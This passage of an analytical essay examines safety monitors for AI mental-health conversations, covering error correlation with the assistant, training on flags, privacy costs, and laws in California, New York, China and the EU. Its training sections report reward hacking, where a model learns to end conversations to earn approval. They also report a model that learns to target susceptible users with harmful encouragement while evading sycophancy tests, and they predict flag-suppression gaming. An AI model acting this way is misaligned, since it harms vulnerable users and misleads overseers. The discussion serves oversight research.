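A monitor can assess the whole conversation instead of scoring each message in isolation. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety layer from the company Sword Health whose classifier works this way. When the classifier detects possible risk, a reasoning model checks whether the user is exaggerating, using a metaphor or describing the past. If this check confirms the risk, the layer gives the assistant a clinical protocol to follow.

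The researchers generated simulated conversations with the layer on and off. Psychologists who didn't know whether the layer was on rated how the assistant responded to risk. The estimated chance of a proportionate response rose from 28.3% to 87.5% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 62.9% to 88.5% for GPT-5-chat. Overreactions rose only slightly with Qwen, from 6.5% to 8.1%, and did not clearly change with GPT-5-chat. A separate layer can therefore greatly improve an assistant's replies without causing many more overreactions, at least in simulations run by the layer's developer.

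The layer also wrongly flagged about 15% of safe conversations. If 0.15% of users were at risk, about 1% of its flags would be correct, though everyday conversations are probably easier to recognise as safe than those about mental health.

The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from detection and how much from the protocol, because the assistant without the layer had neither. Given what Goel and colleagues found, giving the assistant the protocol in every conversation might have produced much of the same gain. Areias and colleagues argue that prompting is not enough, citing earlier research in which more than a third of responses were inappropriate despite system prompts that encouraged good ones. But that research did not test this protocol with these two assistants.

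Supporters of integration can also answer the points about memory and outside action, since developers can give an assistant notes from earlier chats and a tool for calling a human reviewer. However, the tool helps only when the assistant uses it, and an assistant that mistakes despair for a joke will not call anyone.

It makes sense to let the assistant decide what to say next and have a separate monitor trigger actions outside the chat, because those actions need a threshold that someone can inspect and adjust. Ash already works partly this way. Its banner depends only on the classifier, so the banner can appear while the assistant continues an ordinary conversation about a crisis that ended long ago. OpenAI's safety summaries are a more mixed design.

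### How often both would fail

A monitor is useful as a backup only if it catches cases that the assistant mishandles. Let m₁ be the share of risky cases the assistant mishandles, m₂ the share the monitor misses, and r the correlation between the two kinds of failure. The share of risky cases in which both fail is:

m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

The first term is the share of joint failures expected if errors are independent, and the second is the extra share due to correlation. Suppose the assistant mishandles 10% of risky cases and the monitor misses 20%. The first term is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the square root is √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.12. Both fail in 2% of risky cases if their errors are independent, but in 8% if r is 0.5.

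| Correlation (r) | Both fail | Share of the assistant's failures that the monitor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 20% |
| 0.67 | 10% | 0% |

The monitor catches 80% of risky cases in every row, so a developer who knew only its overall sensitivity could not tell whether the monitor caught most of the assistant's failures or none of them.

A less sensitive monitor can be the better backup if its misses are less correlated with the assistant's. Suppose the assistant misses 10% of cases. A monitor that missed 30% independently of the assistant would leave 3% of cases with no protection, compared with 8% for a monitor that missed 20% but whose misses had a correlation of 0.5 with the assistant's. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about methods for keeping AI systems safe. Ten safeguards that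 each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but one time in ten, the same as a single safeguard, if they always failed together.

Ash's assistant gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed. The other three all involved self-injury without suicidal intent. In one of them, the assistant got the user to commit to contacting another person but gave no hotline. These results show that the assistant is a good backup for the classifier. The case for a separate monitor depends on how often the assistant failed when the classifier fired, which *Beyond Simulations* doesn't report.

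Suppose the 456 other conversations that the classifier caught were all true cases, and the assistant handled them all well. The classifier would then have missed all three of the assistant's failures, yet r would be only about 0.18 because the assistant failed so rarely. Providers should therefore publish the share of the assistant's failures that the monitor catches, which is easier to interpret than r.

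### What makes errors correlate

A monitor and an assistant that share a base model may misread the same message for the same reason. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected from random guessing. Agreement was higher for models from the same company and, on another leaderboard, for those with the same architecture.

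Buying the monitor from another company might not help much. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even after accounting for features the models shared. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74–0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and suggests overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning as possible causes.

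Neither result gives a value of r for distress detection. The 60% is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both fail, not how often both fail. Forecasting errors also correlate for a reason unrelated to the models' design. If two good forecasters each give an event a 50% chance, they will be wrong by the same amount whether or not it happens.

Some cases are hard for everyone. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested 48 programs that AI coding agents had written from the same specification. In a million tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. The researchers traced many of these shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. A classic 1986 experiment with human programmers also found correlated failures.

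An indirect remark about suicide is similarly ambiguous. Peart and colleagues cite research suggesting that how and where users share signs of distress can affect a model's response. If someone uses a private joke to say they want to die, an assistant and a monitor could both miss it, even if different companies built them.

Redundancy can still help when errors correlate. When Ron and colleagues let groups of three programs decide by majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million tests. For detecting distress, giving the monitor different information may reduce shared errors more than giving it a different model. A monitor with records of last week's chats could recognise the private joke if the user had explained it in one of them. None of these studies tests this inference.

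### Using flags to train the assistant

A developer with a working monitor may be tempted to use its flags as a training signal, for example by penalising the assistant whenever a user's messages trigger one. The assistant could then reduce flags by helping people, but also by changing the subject, cutting conversations short or responding so coldly that users stop confiding in it.

Suppose 100 users are in distress, 60 of them say so, and the monitor flags 90% of those 60, or 54 users. If training leads the assistant to discourage half of the 60 from speaking up, flags fall to 27. This would look like a 50% improvement to the developer, though all 100 users would still be in distress. The monitor would also no longer be a useful check on the assistant, because the assistant would have learned to keep the flag count low.

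No published experiment appears to have used distress flags in this way, so the prediction is an inference. The closest direct evidence is *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), in which Meta trained versions of its AI assistant partly to earn heart reactions from users. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version trained most strongly for hearts received 28% more of them. But users often give a heart when a conversation ends, and the model learned to end conversations. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason.

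The two versions trained for hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. In one example, a user says their day is going badly, and the original model asks what is on their mind. The reply that scored higher for hearts says that tough times are temporary and offers a list of resources. This is close to the predicted failure, although the model was rewarded for approval rather than for the absence of distress. A more moderate weight on hearts produced no visible gaming of this kind, so careful tuning can limit the problem.

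Researchers already use simulated users' emotions as a reward for training models. *RLVER* (2025) rewards a model according to a simulated user's emotion score at the end of a conversation. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) gives a reply +1 if the simulated user's next emotion is positive and −1 if it is negative. These rewards can encourage kinder replies. But if a reply leads someone to admit to despair for the first time, the second method gives that reply −1, even though the admission may be the best outcome of the conversation. An end-of-conversation reward is safer here because it leaves time for the person to feel better after the admission.

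The form of the reward also matters. *Echo-N1* (2025) trained models for empathetic conversation and found that one type of reward model led to severe gaming, while yes-or-no rewards based on reference answers made training more robust.

A complete ban on using flags in training would be wasteful, since flagged conversations are a good place to find an assistant's mistakes. Clinicians could review those conversations and rate the replies, and the developer could train on the ratings. Training would then reward the assistant for responding well after someone discloses distress. The developer should also keep a second monitor that it does not use for training or for choosing between versions of the model. Even this monitor may lose some value if it shares the first one's blind spots.

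### Exploiting a known vulnerability

Detecting that a user is vulnerable could also help an assistant take advantage of them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most users approved of sound advice, but a few approved when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour.

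Even when only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character. It encouraged their harmful behaviour and acted properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the change.

The researchers tried to prevent this by using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often reduced the behaviour. But in a ticket-booking task, the chatbot stopped telling users that failed bookings had succeeded and instead nudged them to reconsider booking at all.

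These experiments show that training on approval can teach a model to target susceptible users, but the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the signs of susceptibility into their profiles. The experiments did not include a monitor, so it is an inference that a monitor's note, such as "this user relies heavily on the assistant", would work as the same kind of cue. The inference is plausible if the note is present while the developer trains the assistant on approval. A note added only after training could not teach the behaviour, but it could help an already manipulative model identify susceptible users.

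Meta's results make the concern more plausible. Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and companionship, where some users are likely to be lonely or dependent. Han and colleagues did not test whether the model treated vulnerable users differently.

This is a stronger argument against rewarding approval than against separate monitors. An assistant that detects vulnerability by itself can exploit the same information, and developers can't hide that information without making the assistant worse at helping, but they can keep a monitor's notes out of any training that rewards approval. They can also compare the assistant's replies to vulnerable users with its replies to other users, because an average over all users could hide harm to 2% of them.

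### A test with four conditions

A developer could measure what each safeguard contributes by running the same conversations through four setups, with and without context training and with and without the monitor. Context training teaches the assistant to connect earlier signs of distress with later messages. Clinicians who don't know which setup was used would score each result for help, harm and unnecessary intervention. The invented figures below show the share of risky conversations that the assistant handles well in each setup.

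| | Monitor off | Monitor on |
|---|---|---|
| **Context training off** | 50% | 70% |
| **Context training on** | 75% | 80% |

The monitor adds 20 percentage points without context training but only 5 with it. A developer who tested the monitor on an assistant without this training would overestimate its value to a trained assistant fourfold. Training could also make the monitor more useful, if the assistant learned to use its findings.

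The test must include harmless conversations, especially fiction, grief and medical questions. Suppose the monitor also raises the share of harmless conversations with an unnecessary intervention from 2% to 6%. In a million conversations, of which 0.15% are risky, it would improve the response in 75 of the 1,500 risky ones and needlessly interrupt another 40,000 or so harmless ones. That might be acceptable if the interruption is a small banner, but not if it ends the conversation.

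All four conditions should use the same clinical protocol, so that the effect of better instructions isn't attributed to the monitor. When the monitor is "off", the developer should still run it and record its flags, but not act on them. Comparing those flags with the assistant's failures would show how many of the failures the monitor could have caught.

Keeping the conversations identical is harder, because once two assistants reply differently, a real user would write different messages back. Researchers could give both assistants the same fixed transcript and compare only their next replies, which makes the comparison cleaner. Or they could let simulated users continue each conversation many times, which can show whether a good question leads someone to disclose more.

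Existing studies cover parts of this design. Goel and colleagues used four conditions, but with labels in place of a working monitor and written guidance in place of training. Areias and colleagues switched a working monitor on and off but didn't vary the assistant's training, and neither did OpenAI's test of safety context with GPT-6 Astra. A developer that has both versions of its assistant could run all four conditions before release. It would still need post-release data to judge actions outside the chat, such as whether a trusted contact called, because scores for the assistant's replies don't measure them.

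## What does monitoring cost users in privacy and autonomy?

Suppose a user tells an assistant that her family would be better off without her. The provider already stores the message. If a monitor scores it 0.7 for suicidal thinking, the provider also stores a claim about her mental health that she never made and may not know about.

A despair score can be more sensitive information than the message it is based on. A friend might read an ambiguous message as exhaustion after a bad day, but a score of 0.7 looks like a finding even if it is wrong. Anyone with access to the scores could also list the highest-scoring users in seconds, whereas reading millions of conversations to find them would be impossible.

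Privacy documents cover messages more clearly than scores. Anthropic's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy*, which applies in Washington and US states with similar laws, covers information that users provide directly, including symptoms, diagnoses and other information from which someone could infer a person's health. The teacher provided her message, but a classifier would have produced the score, so it is unclear whether the policy covers the score. Anthropic could clarify this by stating that the policy protects both.

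OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) states that the company does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about users. Few readers would then expect the company to estimate whether they are suicidal. The statement appears among disclosures that state laws require, and OpenAI could argue that it makes this estimate to prevent harm, or that a passing crisis is not a characteristic. Even if either argument is legally sound, the statement gives users a poor idea of what happens to the teacher's message.

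### Where the claim can go

If the teacher deletes her chat, both companies normally remove it from their systems within 30 days, with exceptions for safety and legal reasons. One exception, described in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, covers chats that automated systems flag as breaking the Usage Policy. Anthropic keeps the text of these chats for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. It could therefore still hold a score years after deleting the text needed to check it.

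Anthropic doesn't specify whether flags from its self-harm classifier fall under this rule. They probably shouldn't, since expressing despair doesn't violate any policy, but a request for self-harm methods could trigger both kinds of system.

OpenAI announced its safety summaries without explaining whether users can read, correct or delete them. Deleting a chat might not delete the summary made from it. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete memories saved from it by ChatGPT's ordinary memory feature, so users have to delete both. They can do this only because they can see their saved memories.

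Human reviewers may also read the conversation. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* contains an unusually clear promise that ChatGPT will warn the user before any reviewer sees the conversation under that feature or the contact hears anything. OpenAI describes no similar warning when reviewers assess possible violence. Warning someone who may be planning an attack could be dangerous, but that danger mostly disappears once a reviewer has dismissed the flag, so the company could tell the user then.

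A flag can also override a user's choice about training. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, compared Anthropic's privacy policy before and after its July 2026 update. Under both versions, Anthropic uses conversations flagged for safety review to improve its models even if the user has opted out of training. It separates flagged content from the user's identity before training its safety classifiers, but may reconnect the two to enforce its rules. The earlier version applied this to possible breaches of the Usage Policy, and the new one adds "harmful content".

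Anthropic has a good reason to want these conversations, because a classifier trained without real examples of distress would probably make more mistakes. But a user who opts out may care most about these conversations. In its article on data storage, Anthropic promises not to use chats for future training once the user turns the setting off, without mentioning the exception. It could at least ask people for permission some weeks after a flag, when they are likely to be calmer.

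Both companies also reserve the right to share data with third parties. Anthropic's new policy allows disclosure to law enforcement or others when the company believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or property. The old policy already allowed disclosure to protect anyone's health and safety, so the change is smaller than it appears. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes it only as "added clarity around when data may be shared with third parties".

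OpenAI may share data with authorities or other third parties to protect users or the public. In 2025, its practice was not to refer self-harm cases to the police, but its privacy policy does not require this, so the teacher would be relying on a practice that OpenAI could change.

Governments can also demand data. Anthropic publishes half-yearly reports on government requests for conversation content, other records or emergency disclosure. OpenAI may keep data for longer if it receives a valid subpoena. If the teacher were in a custody dispute, the other parent's lawyer might find a score of 0.7 more useful than her ambiguous message, even though the score proves less. The safest protection is for the provider not to keep the score, so that lawyers and governments can't obtain it from the provider.

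Monitoring data could also be used for advertising. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) states that the company uses past chats to personalise advertisements for consenting users on its Free and Go plans. In an announcement, OpenAI says safety summaries are not for general personalisation, which is the right limit. Users would be better protected if OpenAI also promised in its privacy policy that no distress score will reach the advertising system.

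### Will people stop disclosing distress?

The Indian broadcaster NDTV argues that if users know a chatbot might alert their parents or spouse, they may stop being honest in the one place they felt safe talking. NDTV offers no data on how often this happens, but the concern is plausible, especially for someone who has had a frightening police visit or worries about losing custody of a child.

A monitor can lose its whole benefit if it deters people from confiding in the assistant. Suppose 1,000 people at risk would confide in an unmonitored assistant, and its replies would lead 20% of them to get help. Adding a monitor raises this to 25% of those who still confide. If the monitor deters nobody, the number who get help rises from 200 to 250. But if it deters 200 people and they get no help, the number is back to 200 (0.25 × 800). If it deters 300, the number falls to 175, fewer than without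 the monitor.

If h₀ is the share of users who get help without the monitor and h₁ is the share who get help with it, the gain from monitoring disappears when the proportion of users it deters reaches 1 − h₀/h₁. A provider would have to measure all three quantities. The people deterred may also be those with the most to lose from a report, and an average would not show this.

Some people who have been suicidal want others to know, like the peer support group members who asked for a way to choose a contact in advance. Someone who has told only a chatbot may feel differently. Monitoring may also put people off in less serious conversations. UX Magazine described users who left after realising that Claude was assessing them.

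Making alerts opt-in reduces users' fear of a surprise call to a relative, and withholding the transcript keeps their exact words private. However, the contact still learns from OpenAI's sample notice that the user discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern, which is the information many people most want to keep private.

The scanning itself also isn't opt-in. OpenAI lists privacy controls for training, memory, deletion and advertising, but none for switching off safety monitoring. Someone who never enrols a trusted contact is therefore still monitored, but without the benefit of that feature. A Temporary Chat, which ChatGPT leaves out of the user's history, may still remain on OpenAI's systems for more than 30 days for safety or legal reasons.

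A provider could test how its explanation of monitoring affects what users disclose, without hiding anything from them. It could give every new user an accurate explanation but randomly vary whether it begins with who might see a flagged chat or with the help a flag can bring. Volunteers could later report whether they had held anything back.

### Treating adults as incapable

An adult may want to talk about death without anyone trying to change their mind. Someone with a terminal illness might be considering a legal assisted death, while someone who has had suicidal thoughts for years might use the conversation to get through the evening. A helpline may be useful to both, but an assistant that keeps suggesting one can imply that they are not fit to discuss their own lives. Adults made a similar complaint about ChatGPT's safety routing.

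NDTV quotes Samir Parikh, director of mental health at the hospital group Fortis Healthcare, who says a therapist knows when and how to involve another person, "and that ideally is always with consent". A therapist can ask the patient which relative would help and which would make things worse. OpenAI notifies an adult's trusted contact only if that adult has enrolled one. NDTV asks whether ChatGPT has become a "mandatory reporter", but this comparison is misleading because a mandatory reporter has a legal duty to report.

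Choosing a contact in advance can also increase a person's autonomy. If the teacher knows that she withdraws when in despair, she can decide on a calm day that her sister should be told when it happens. Overriding her wishes during a crisis might then respect her earlier, more considered choice. But she may have changed her mind for a good reason, such as a quarrel with her sister, and a monitor is unlikely to detect that. OpenAI lets users remove their contact at any time, which is the safer rule when a flag can easily be wrong.

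OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* explains, however, that a contact receives a brief notification when the user removes them. That message could be dangerous if the contact is a controlling partner who pressured the user into enrolling them. The notification has a purpose, because a contact who doesn't know about the removal might assume that OpenAI would still alert them. OpenAI could instead let users choose whether to send it, or let them pause alerts without telling anyone.

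### Sadness, faith and fiction

A person who writes "God spoke to me this morning" may be describing prayer, a poem or a hallucination. Psychiatrists consider a person's culture and religion before they call a belief delusional, but a monitor may have only a few lines of text. Nimesh Desai, a senior psychiatrist quoted by NDTV, questions whether developers can build algorithms that capture the nuances of unusual thinking.

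Even rare mistakes could distort estimates of how common mental illness is among users. Suppose one user in 20 writes about a religious experience in a given week, and a monitor mistakes one in 200 of them for psychosis. The monitor would then wrongly flag 0.025% of all users. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so these errors would equal more than a third of that figure. The first two rates are invented, and OpenAI's estimate may contain no such errors.

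The earlier example of a monitor that added up ten sad messages showed the same problem with ordinary grief. With fiction, much depends on what the developer tells the user. Anthropic deliberately shows its banner for some stories about suicide. A novelist can easily accept a message that "resources are available", but would have good reason to object if the company recorded the novelist as suicidal.

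A narrow scope is the best protection for users. OpenAI limits safety summaries to suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so a religious belief alone should not lead to one. The same limit means the summaries don't help someone who is becoming manic but not threatening harm. The scope could also widen, since OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, where a user's curiosity could be mistaken for intent to cause harm.

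Users also need a way to contest a flag. OpenAI reviews appeals against account bans, but a flag can change how a user is treated without leading to a ban. European users have the right to ask OpenAI to correct their personal data, and to object when the company relies on legitimate interests to process it. The right to correction is hard to use here because users would struggle to prove what state they were in during a past conversation.

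Formal requests are also slow. Under European and UK law, Anthropic allows itself a month to respond, and up to two more if the request is complex. OpenAI aims to complete a trusted-contact review in under an hour. To prevent a mistaken notice, the user would therefore need a way to object when the warning appears. OpenAI could add a reply box and require the reviewer to read the response. Some people in danger would falsely insist that they were fine, so the reviewer should weigh an objection as evidence, not treat it as an automatic veto.

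### Who bears the errors

Human review won't necessarily correct a monitor's mistakes about people who write in a language or style it handles badly, because a reviewer may misread the same idiom as the classifier and confirm the error. NDTV's article expresses hope that OpenAI's reviewers understand Indian and other cultural nuances, but gives no evidence about whether they do.

Even if error rates were equal across groups, mistakes would harm some users more than others. A mistaken notice to a supportive sister might lead to an awkward phone call, while the same notice to a hostile parent might get a teenager thrown out of their home. An unnecessary police visit could be far more frightening for a migrant with uncertain legal status than for a citizen. Providers therefore need to examine what happened to people after false flags, as well as how many each group received.

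The benefits are unequal too. The trusted-contact feature cannot help users who have nobody to ask, even though isolation may be part of why they confide in a chatbot. Greater accuracy would not fix this, but a provider could let these users nominate a support organisation that had agreed to take part and had enough staff.

Checking for unequal errors across groups creates another privacy problem. To compare false flags by religion or ethnicity, a provider needs to know these details about the people it flagged. Inferring them from chats would add more sensitive guesses to the one already made about the user's state. A better approach would be to ask volunteers, keep their answers out of the live system and publish only group totals. But people who distrust the provider may not volunteer, and they could be the ones most affected.

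### One case under three designs

The teacher's message could lead to three very different interventions. For the comparison, suppose that she has chosen her sister as her trusted contact.

| | Shows a resource | Alters the replies | Informs another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Existing example** | Claude's helpline banner | ChatGPT's safety summaries | ChatGPT's trusted contact |
| **What she notices** | A banner she can dismiss | Perhaps nothing | A warning, then possibly a call from her sister |
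| **Who else learns of the concern** | Nobody, unless she contacts a helpline | A model, in later chats | Reviewers, and her sister if they confirm it |
| **How long the effect lasts** | Usually minutes | A limited time that OpenAI doesn't specify | As long as her sister remembers |
| **Cost if she was only tired** | A brief interruption | Guarded answers she can't explain | Worry and a disclosure she can't take back |

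The crisis banner places little burden on the user, who can close it and needs to trust Anthropic only with a message it already had. Showing it by default is reasonable, because requiring users to opt in would spare them a small annoyance but leave out people in crisis who had never opened the settings.

Altering the replies may feel milder than calling her sister, but it is harder for her to notice. Like the novelist who asked about paracetamol, she might get guarded answers because of a summary she has never seen. In OpenAI's comparison, users showed no preference between everyday replies with and without summaries. That is reassuring about quality, but it also suggests that users can't count on noticing a summary's effects and objecting to it. A visible note, with a button to correct or delete it, would give her a real choice. But someone in danger could also delete the warning, so the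 provider might reasonably delay deletion for a day or two in the most serious cases.

Informing her sister requires a different kind of trust. The teacher has to consider how her sister will react, whether their relationship can bear it, and whether she wants her sister to know at all. Accepting a helpline banner doesn't settle any of this, and agreeing to a call from her sister doesn't mean she wants a hidden note to affect the answers she gets for weeks. She might reasonably prefer the call because she would at least know it had happened.

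The provider would therefore learn very little about what she had agreed to from a single checkbox for "safety features". It could show the banner by default, explain the notes when it first creates one, and ask separately before it involves another person. OpenAI already asks adults for that last kind of consent, through a box in the trusted-contact settings. A provider can't make every intervention depend on consent, because someone planning to attack others would refuse. But the danger to other people is what justifies that exception, so it doesn't give the provider general permission to disclose the despair of someone who threatens nobody else.

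## What do laws require providers to detect, and what do they restrict?

New York, California and China now require some chatbot providers to notice when a user may be suicidal. New York's law took effect in November 2025, California's in January 2026 and China's in July 2026. But European law restricts what these providers may infer about a person's health.

| Demand | California, SB 243 | New York | China |
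|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Required, with details published online | Required | Internal emergency plans |
| Detecting suicidal expression | Implied by the duty to refer | Explicit, with "reasonable efforts" | Explicit, as part of identifying users in danger |
| Noticing emotion or dependence | No | No | Yes, for extreme emotions and signs of over-dependence |
| Referral or support | Crisis services | Crisis services | Calming messages, encouragement to seek help and practical assistance |
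| Telling a third party | No | No | Guardian or emergency contact |
| Reporting | Yearly count of referrals from July 2027 | No | Safety assessments sent to the regulator |

### California and New York

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), bars operators from running a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a notice referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

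Most of the protocol concerns what the chatbot writes, but the need to detect suicidal ideation comes from the referral requirement. From July 2027, operators must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how they detect it, even if they try to avoid having to detect it by showing every user a hotline all the time.

What the user expresses triggers the requirement, whatever their actual condition. A suicidal user who writes only about hotels would not trigger it, but a novelist writing a suicidal character's lines might. Since the law doesn't penalise unnecessary notices, a cautious operator will set a low threshold for showing them, as Anthropic does for its banner.

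The law also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the California Legislature did not define those methods or set a minimum accuracy. An operator could cite a validated clinical questionnaire, or a test of how often its classifier agrees with clinicians who read the same chats, though the test would provide far more information about the classifier.

The yearly reports won't fill this gap, because they must include the number of referral notices but don't have to include how many were correct. In the earlier example of a million users, the monitor with 99% specificity produced 11,335 flags, 1,350 of them correct. If its sensitivity halved, it would miss another 675 people at risk, but flags would fall by only 6%, to 10,660. An official reading the yearly count could easily overlook the change.

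SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. It is less clear whether missing one message is a violation. The operator must maintain a protocol, so it could argue that even a good protocol sometimes fails, while a bereaved family could argue that a protocol that showed no notice did not do what the law requires.

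New York's wording is more lenient toward imperfect detection. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires an AI companion to contain a protocol that takes "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm. The protocol must include both detection and a referral to crisis services. A monitor that misses some cases could therefore still comply, though the section doesn't specify an error rate at which efforts stop being reasonable.

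New York's attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to the lawyer Mitrani in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. The attorney general can act before anyone is hurt, whereas a private plaintiff in California has to show an injury. But users in New York depend on the attorney general choosing to act.

### Do the two laws cover general assistants?

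California's SB 243 probably covers ChatGPT and similar assistants. It defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. The law exempts bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. An assistant that helps the same user with a spreadsheet and a divorce doesn't fit that exemption well, particularly if it remembers the divorce in later conversations. The technology site Built In also interprets the law as covering general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

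A provider could argue that it designed its product for work, even if some customers use it for companionship. This argument is weak in California, where the definition depends on what the system is capable of, but stronger in New York. New York's law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue. It exempts systems designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

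One law could therefore cover an assistant that the other does not. A provider that wants to avoid litigating whether its assistant is covered can follow both laws throughout the United States, since neither requires much more than a classifier and a helpline referral.

### China's rules

China's rules go further in what providers must notice and whom they must tell. They apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's Japanese translation of the full text, sets out a graded response:

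- If a user shows extreme emotional swings, the provider must promptly generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help.
- If a user is clearly in a life-threatening situation, such as an attempt at suicide or self-harm, the provider must intervene, offer help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The same applies to a user who faces or has suffered a major financial loss.
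- If a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, the provider must remind them prominently that an AI generated the content.

Providers must also remind all users, after every two hours of continuous use, to watch their time. To do this, providers only have to measure time, but the dependence rule requires some judgement about the user. For example, two people might each talk to an AI companion for an hour a day, one for fun and the other because they have stopped seeing friends.

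China's duty to contact someone also covers adult users. Providers must ask users for their age and for a guardian or emergency contact when they register. OpenAI's Trusted Contact is optional, and OpenAI warns the user and has a person review the case before notifying the contact. China's rules require none of these safeguards, so a false alarm could reach a relative without anyone having checked it. The rules do require providers to protect privacy while identifying risks.

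The fines under China's rules are small. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the highest at about $30,000, for violations that endanger life or health and cause harm. New York's maximum penalty reaches that amount in two days. Chinese authorities can also shut down a service, which is a much greater threat. The firm thinks the rules are unlikely to apply to providers outside China.

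Work assistants, question-answering services and educational tools are exempt unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. A general assistant could lose that exemption if its users start confiding in it. CNA's *'Like my lover': Chinese users bid farewell to AI companions* reports that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao suspended their custom agent and companion features just before the rules took effect. This suggests their owners saw those features as the main legal risk, but it doesn't show how the rules apply to an ordinary chat about grief.

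*人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026), an article in a Chinese social science journal, criticises the definitions as unclear and objects that the rules identify vulnerable groups by a single criterion. It proposes taking mental condition into account. The rules' special protections are for minors and older people, so a 35-year-old with a history of psychosis gets only the general ones. But to give that person special protection, a provider would have to collect or infer more sensitive data to learn about the psychosis.

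### What changed from the draft

The December 2025 draft came much closer to requiring user-state monitoring by name. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025) would have required providers to have a "user state recognition" capability and to assess users' emotions and dependence. A human would have had to take over the conversation if a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm.

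The final text contains neither the phrase nor the human takeover, but it keeps the call to the family. The takeover would have been expensive because providers would have needed trained staff around the clock, but it would also have involved a person after the classifier flagged a user and before the family was called.

Even without the phrase, providers have to detect extreme emotion and dependence in order to respond to them. The final rules also require providers to identify users' safety risks promptly, and providers' safety self-assessments must cover how they identify users in extreme situations. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) describes the rules as requiring platforms to detect emotional distress. However, the rules no longer explicitly require providers to routinely assess every user's emotions and dependence.

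The final version requires more in other respects. It requires providers to collect emergency contacts for users in general, while the draft required this only for minors and older users. It also adds financial loss to the reasons for contacting someone, which the draft included only for older users.

The scope, however, became narrower. The draft covered emotional interaction of any kind, and the final version added the word "continuing" and an exemption for work assistants. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) warned that the draft could burden makers of chatbots as well as makers of AI companions.

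One deleted provision of the draft required a provider that found a major safety hazard in a *user* to restrict or suspend that person's service, keep records and report to the authorities. In City-Yuwa's translation, the corresponding article covers hazards in the *service* and requires records but no report. Other Chinese laws may still oblige a company to report a user, but these rules do not generally require it when a provider detects a hazard.

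### European limits on inference

The EU's AI Act regulates emotion recognition, but its definition leaves out most chat monitors. It covers systems that identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, which comes from technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics such as a face or a voice. A monitor that analyses only the words a user typed doesn't use biometric data, even if it estimates the user's despair after every message.

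The European Commission took this view in its 2025 guidelines on the Act's prohibited practices. Under the guidelines, the definition covers inferring emotion from the way someone types, but not from the content of a text. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but they follow the Act's wording closely.

The distinction will matter more as people speak to assistants instead of typing. The definition would probably cover a monitor that checked for a trembling or flat voice. It would probably not cover the analysis in Mind Companion, the therapy agent described earlier, which converts speech to text first. The Act lists emotion recognition as high-risk, requires those who use it to inform the people exposed to it, and bans it in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. Tone of voice may carry signs of distress that are missing from the words, so these rules could apply to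 the more informative type of monitor.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does cover text. It prohibits processing data about a person's health, including mental health, unless an exception applies. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this kind of protection can cover information that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct.

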